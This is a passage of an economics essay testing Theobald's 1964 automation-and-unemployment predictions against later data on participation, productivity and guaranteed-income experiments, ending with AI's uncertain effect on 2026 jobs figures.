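Unemployment was very high in 1975, 1982 and 2010, and fell afterward each time. Output per hour grew 3.0% a year between 1960 and 1973 but 1.1% a year between 1973 and 1981, while unemployment rose from 4.9% to 7.6%. If machines had been driving people out of work in the 1970s, output per hour should have risen unusually fast, because firms would have been making the same goods with fewer people. Between 1997 and 2005 output per hour grew 3.3% a year, and in the middle of that boom unemployment fell to its lowest level since 1969.

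The years 2009 and 2010 fit Theobald's account better. Output per hour rose by about 3.5% a year while more than 9% of the labour force was out of work. But a financial crisis had just cut spending, and employers hired again as the economy recovered.

Theobald returned to the argument in *At the Crossroads* (1984), produced for the twentieth anniversary of *The Triple Revolution*. Unemployment was then 7.5%, well above its level when he signed the memorandum in 1964, but nearly 36 million more people had jobs.

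### People who stop looking

The memorandum's signers were right that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The government counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are available for work and either have actively looked for it in the past four weeks or are awaiting recall from a layoff. Someone who stops looking leaves the labour force, and the unemployment rate falls even though nobody has found a job.

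Labour-force participation, the share of the population either working or looking for work, is therefore a useful check. It did decline before the memorandum, as the committee said, from 60.0% in 1956 to 58.7% in 1963. If it had stayed at 60.0%, the labour force of 1963 would have been about 1.6 million larger. If all of those additional people had been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been 7.7% instead of 5.7%. That is a serious difference, but 1.6 million is less than half of the 4 million people the committee added to the official count. The size of the decline also depends on the starting year, since participation was only 58.9% in 1953.

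Participation then rose to 59.6% in 1967 while unemployment fell. If unemployment had fallen because discouraged workers stopped looking for jobs, participation should have fallen too. It seems more likely that some of those who had given up came back once employers were hiring, as one would expect from the National Commission's picture of a hiring queue. Participation kept rising for three decades, largely because more women took paid jobs. This is why a larger share of the population was in work in 1982, with unemployment at 9.7%, than in 1967, with unemployment at 3.8%.

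Since 2000, labor force participation has fallen by more than five percentage points, equivalent to about 14 million people in today's population. Much of the decline is due to ageing. Among people aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for college and too young to retire, participation was 83.8% in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Labor Force Participation Rate*.

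Less educated men have fared worse. The American Institute for Boys and Men found that over the past 50 years, labour force participation among men in their prime working years fell by about 8 percentage points for those with a high school education or less, compared with about 3 points for college graduates. It attributes this partly to weaker demand for the labour of men without degrees. These are the unskilled workers Theobald and Seligman worried about, and the pessimists were partly right about some of them, though a decline of 8 points over half a century is far from the end of work.

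The official unemployment figure still leaves out many people who want jobs. In October 2026, 7.1 million people were officially unemployed, and another 6.0 million outside the labour force said they wanted a job. The combined total was almost twice the official count, much as the committee claimed for 1964. But only 448,000 of the 6.0 million met the narrow official definition of a discouraged worker, which covers people who have looked for work within the past year but stopped because they believe there are no jobs for them.

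Some of the inequality the committee described has also lasted. Unemployment among teenagers was 13.9% in October, close to the 15% the committee reported. The rate for Black workers was 6.6%, compared with 3.7% for white workers.

### How much more the economy can produce

Theobald expected computers to make output nearly unlimited. The official growth rates for successive periods, taken together, suggest that an hour of work now produces about three times as much as it did in 1967. If output per hour had continued to grow at the 3.5% a year that the committee cited, an hour of work would now produce more than seven times as much.

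Some of the shortfall could be measurement error. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) explains that statisticians have trouble adjusting for inflation when products are new or improving quickly. But for the committee's rate to be correct, measured output would have to be less than half of true output, which is hard to believe.

Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years and equal to the average since 1947.

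Theobald's abundance also meant that the economy could produce more than people had the money to buy, so firms should struggle to raise prices. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, put inflation at 3.7%, and Americans have struggled with rising prices for about five years. Whether the cause is excess spending or costly supplies, people are competing for scarce goods. A country that produces three times as much per hour can certainly afford to look after its poor, but this argument for a guaranteed income does not depend on unlimited output.

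### Testing a guaranteed income

Policymakers never adopted Theobald's constitutional right to an income, but researchers did test a relative of it, the negative income tax that the National Commission had discussed. They calculated each family's payment as follows:

payment = guarantee − reduction rate × earnings

*The negative income tax* (1981) reports that one of the experiments offered, on average, a guarantee near the poverty line, which was $6,191 for a family of four in 1977, and reduced it by 50 cents for each dollar earned. On those terms, a family earning $4,000 would lose $2,000 and receive $4,191, for a total income of $8,191. The payments would stop once it earned $12,382.

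Like Theobald's proposal, a negative income tax pays people whether or not they work. But he wanted a right that no agency could suspend or limit, and if one takes that literally, the payment would stay the same however much a person earned. A negative income tax discourages work in two ways. The money makes a job less necessary, and the payment shrinks as earnings rise, so a person on a 50% reduction rate keeps only half of any extra dollar. A fixed payment has only the first effect on the people who receive it, although somebody must pay higher taxes to fund it.

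Between 1968 and 1982, researchers enrolled more than 8,700 families in four American experiments. They assigned some at random to a negative income tax and the rest to a control group. Burtless, in *The Work Response*, compared the hours the two groups worked:

| Experiment | Families | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours | Single mothers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | −1.2% | −24.6% | not included |
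| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | −2.8% | −27.9% | no estimate given |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | −6.5% | +5.0% | −30.0% |
| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 | −8.8% | −17.9% | −14.0% |

Across the experiments, husbands worked about 7% fewer hours, and wives and single mothers about 17% fewer. In Gary, Seattle and Denver, where researchers looked into the reasons, most of the reduction came from longer spells without a job. People who kept their jobs worked nearly the same weekly hours as before.

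In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more in payments than the control group but earned almost $1,800 less. The programme therefore spent $3 for every $1 it added to these families' incomes. Burtless doubted that most taxpayers would accept that.

Two biases distort these results in opposite directions. Families on the programme could get more money by hiding earnings, and when researchers checked official wage records in Gary, the whole apparent fall in earnings disappeared. But most families knew the payments would last only three years, so few would have risked giving up a good job. Some families in Seattle and Denver received payments for five years, and at the lowest point, husbands worked 13% fewer hours, wives 27% fewer and single mothers 32% fewer. Burtless concluded that the experiments probably understated the effect of a permanent and generous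 programme.

Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, also think the usual estimates are too low, at least for two-parent families. They found that the treatment and control groups in Gary and Seattle were not properly comparable, and that earlier researchers had discarded about half of the New Jersey sample. With fuller data from New Jersey and from a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, they estimate that the share of wives in work fell by 17% to 26% and wives' hours by 32% to 36%. The reductions for men were 6% to 10% in Manitoba, Denver and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey experiment.

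The same paper found benefits that the original American researchers had hardly looked for. Women in Manitoba who received the payments were happier, more satisfied with their marriages and more socially active, so some of the lost working time may have been well spent.

A more recent trial came closer to Theobald's idea, because the payments did not shrink as people earned more. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, first published in 2024, compared 1,000 low-income people in two states who received $1,000 a month for three years with a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. The estimated fall in recipients' other income was about $1,800 a year in one version of the paper and about $2,000 in another. Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in work than the control group, and worked one or two hours less a week.

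The recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, so they lost about 16 to 18 cents of other income for each additional dollar. The couples in Seattle and Denver lost about 67 cents. The comparison is rough because the people, the period and the size of the payments differed, but the gap is what one would expect if reducing payments as earnings rise further discourages work. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

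Other trials have found even smaller effects. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Most of these trials were small, so the average is weaker evidence of what a national programme would do than the results of the larger trials.

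Most people, then, keep working when they have a modest guaranteed income, though some work noticeably less. This is evidence against critics' fear that everyone would stop, but it does not support Theobald's claim that income would *have* to be separated from jobs. He could regard a fall in working hours as harmless because he thought the jobs were disappearing anyway. As long as employers still want the workers, each hour withdrawn reduces output.

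The division of income may be a better argument for Theobald's proposal than unemployment. Workers' pay and benefits made up 53.0% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Owners of capital can receive a growing share of a country's output even when almost everyone who wants a job has one. The *New York Review*'s reviewer foresaw this possibility in 1966, when he argued that a minimum income might be needed even without mass unemployment. But the workers' share alone does not show how much of the decline is due to machines.

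### AI and the jobs figures

Theobald's and Michael's predictions about machines have held up better than their predictions about jobs. AI agents can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In 1962, Michael expected machines to match the original thinking of most middle-level people within two decades. He was about forty years too early, but the idea now sounds plausible.

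The effect on employment is much harder to find. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported some evidence that AI made people more productive at particular tasks, but thought too few people were using it at work to raise national productivity immediately. A year later, productivity growth was still close to its long-run average.

There is no clear pattern across industries either. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026, and finance lost 13,000. Professional and business services gained 108,000 over the same three months, although much of the work in those services is writing, analysis and programming that AI does well. Spending on AI also creates jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 in November. These totals do not show whether AI is replacing some workers within a growing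 industry or keeping firms from hiring beginners.

The unemployment rate has become difficult to interpret. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by 178,000. *The Triple Revolution* warned about this effect. A single month proves little, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics regards a change in payroll jobs as statistically significant only when it reaches about 122,000. But the labour force had also shrunk by a million over the year.

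Low immigration could explain why weak hiring has not pushed up unemployment, regardless of discouraged workers or AI. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. In 1964 the labour force was growing by more than 100,000 people a month, so such weak hiring would soon have raised unemployment. Today AI could reduce the demand for workers without raising unemployment much if the number of workers was also falling.

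Pay should help distinguish the two explanations. If employers are short of workers, they should be bidding wages up, but if AI is making workers less necessary, wages should be weak. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, called the November report "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was at or very near full employment. But hourly wages had risen by only 3% in a year, less than prices. A broader measure of pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity report, which includes benefits, rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as output per hour.
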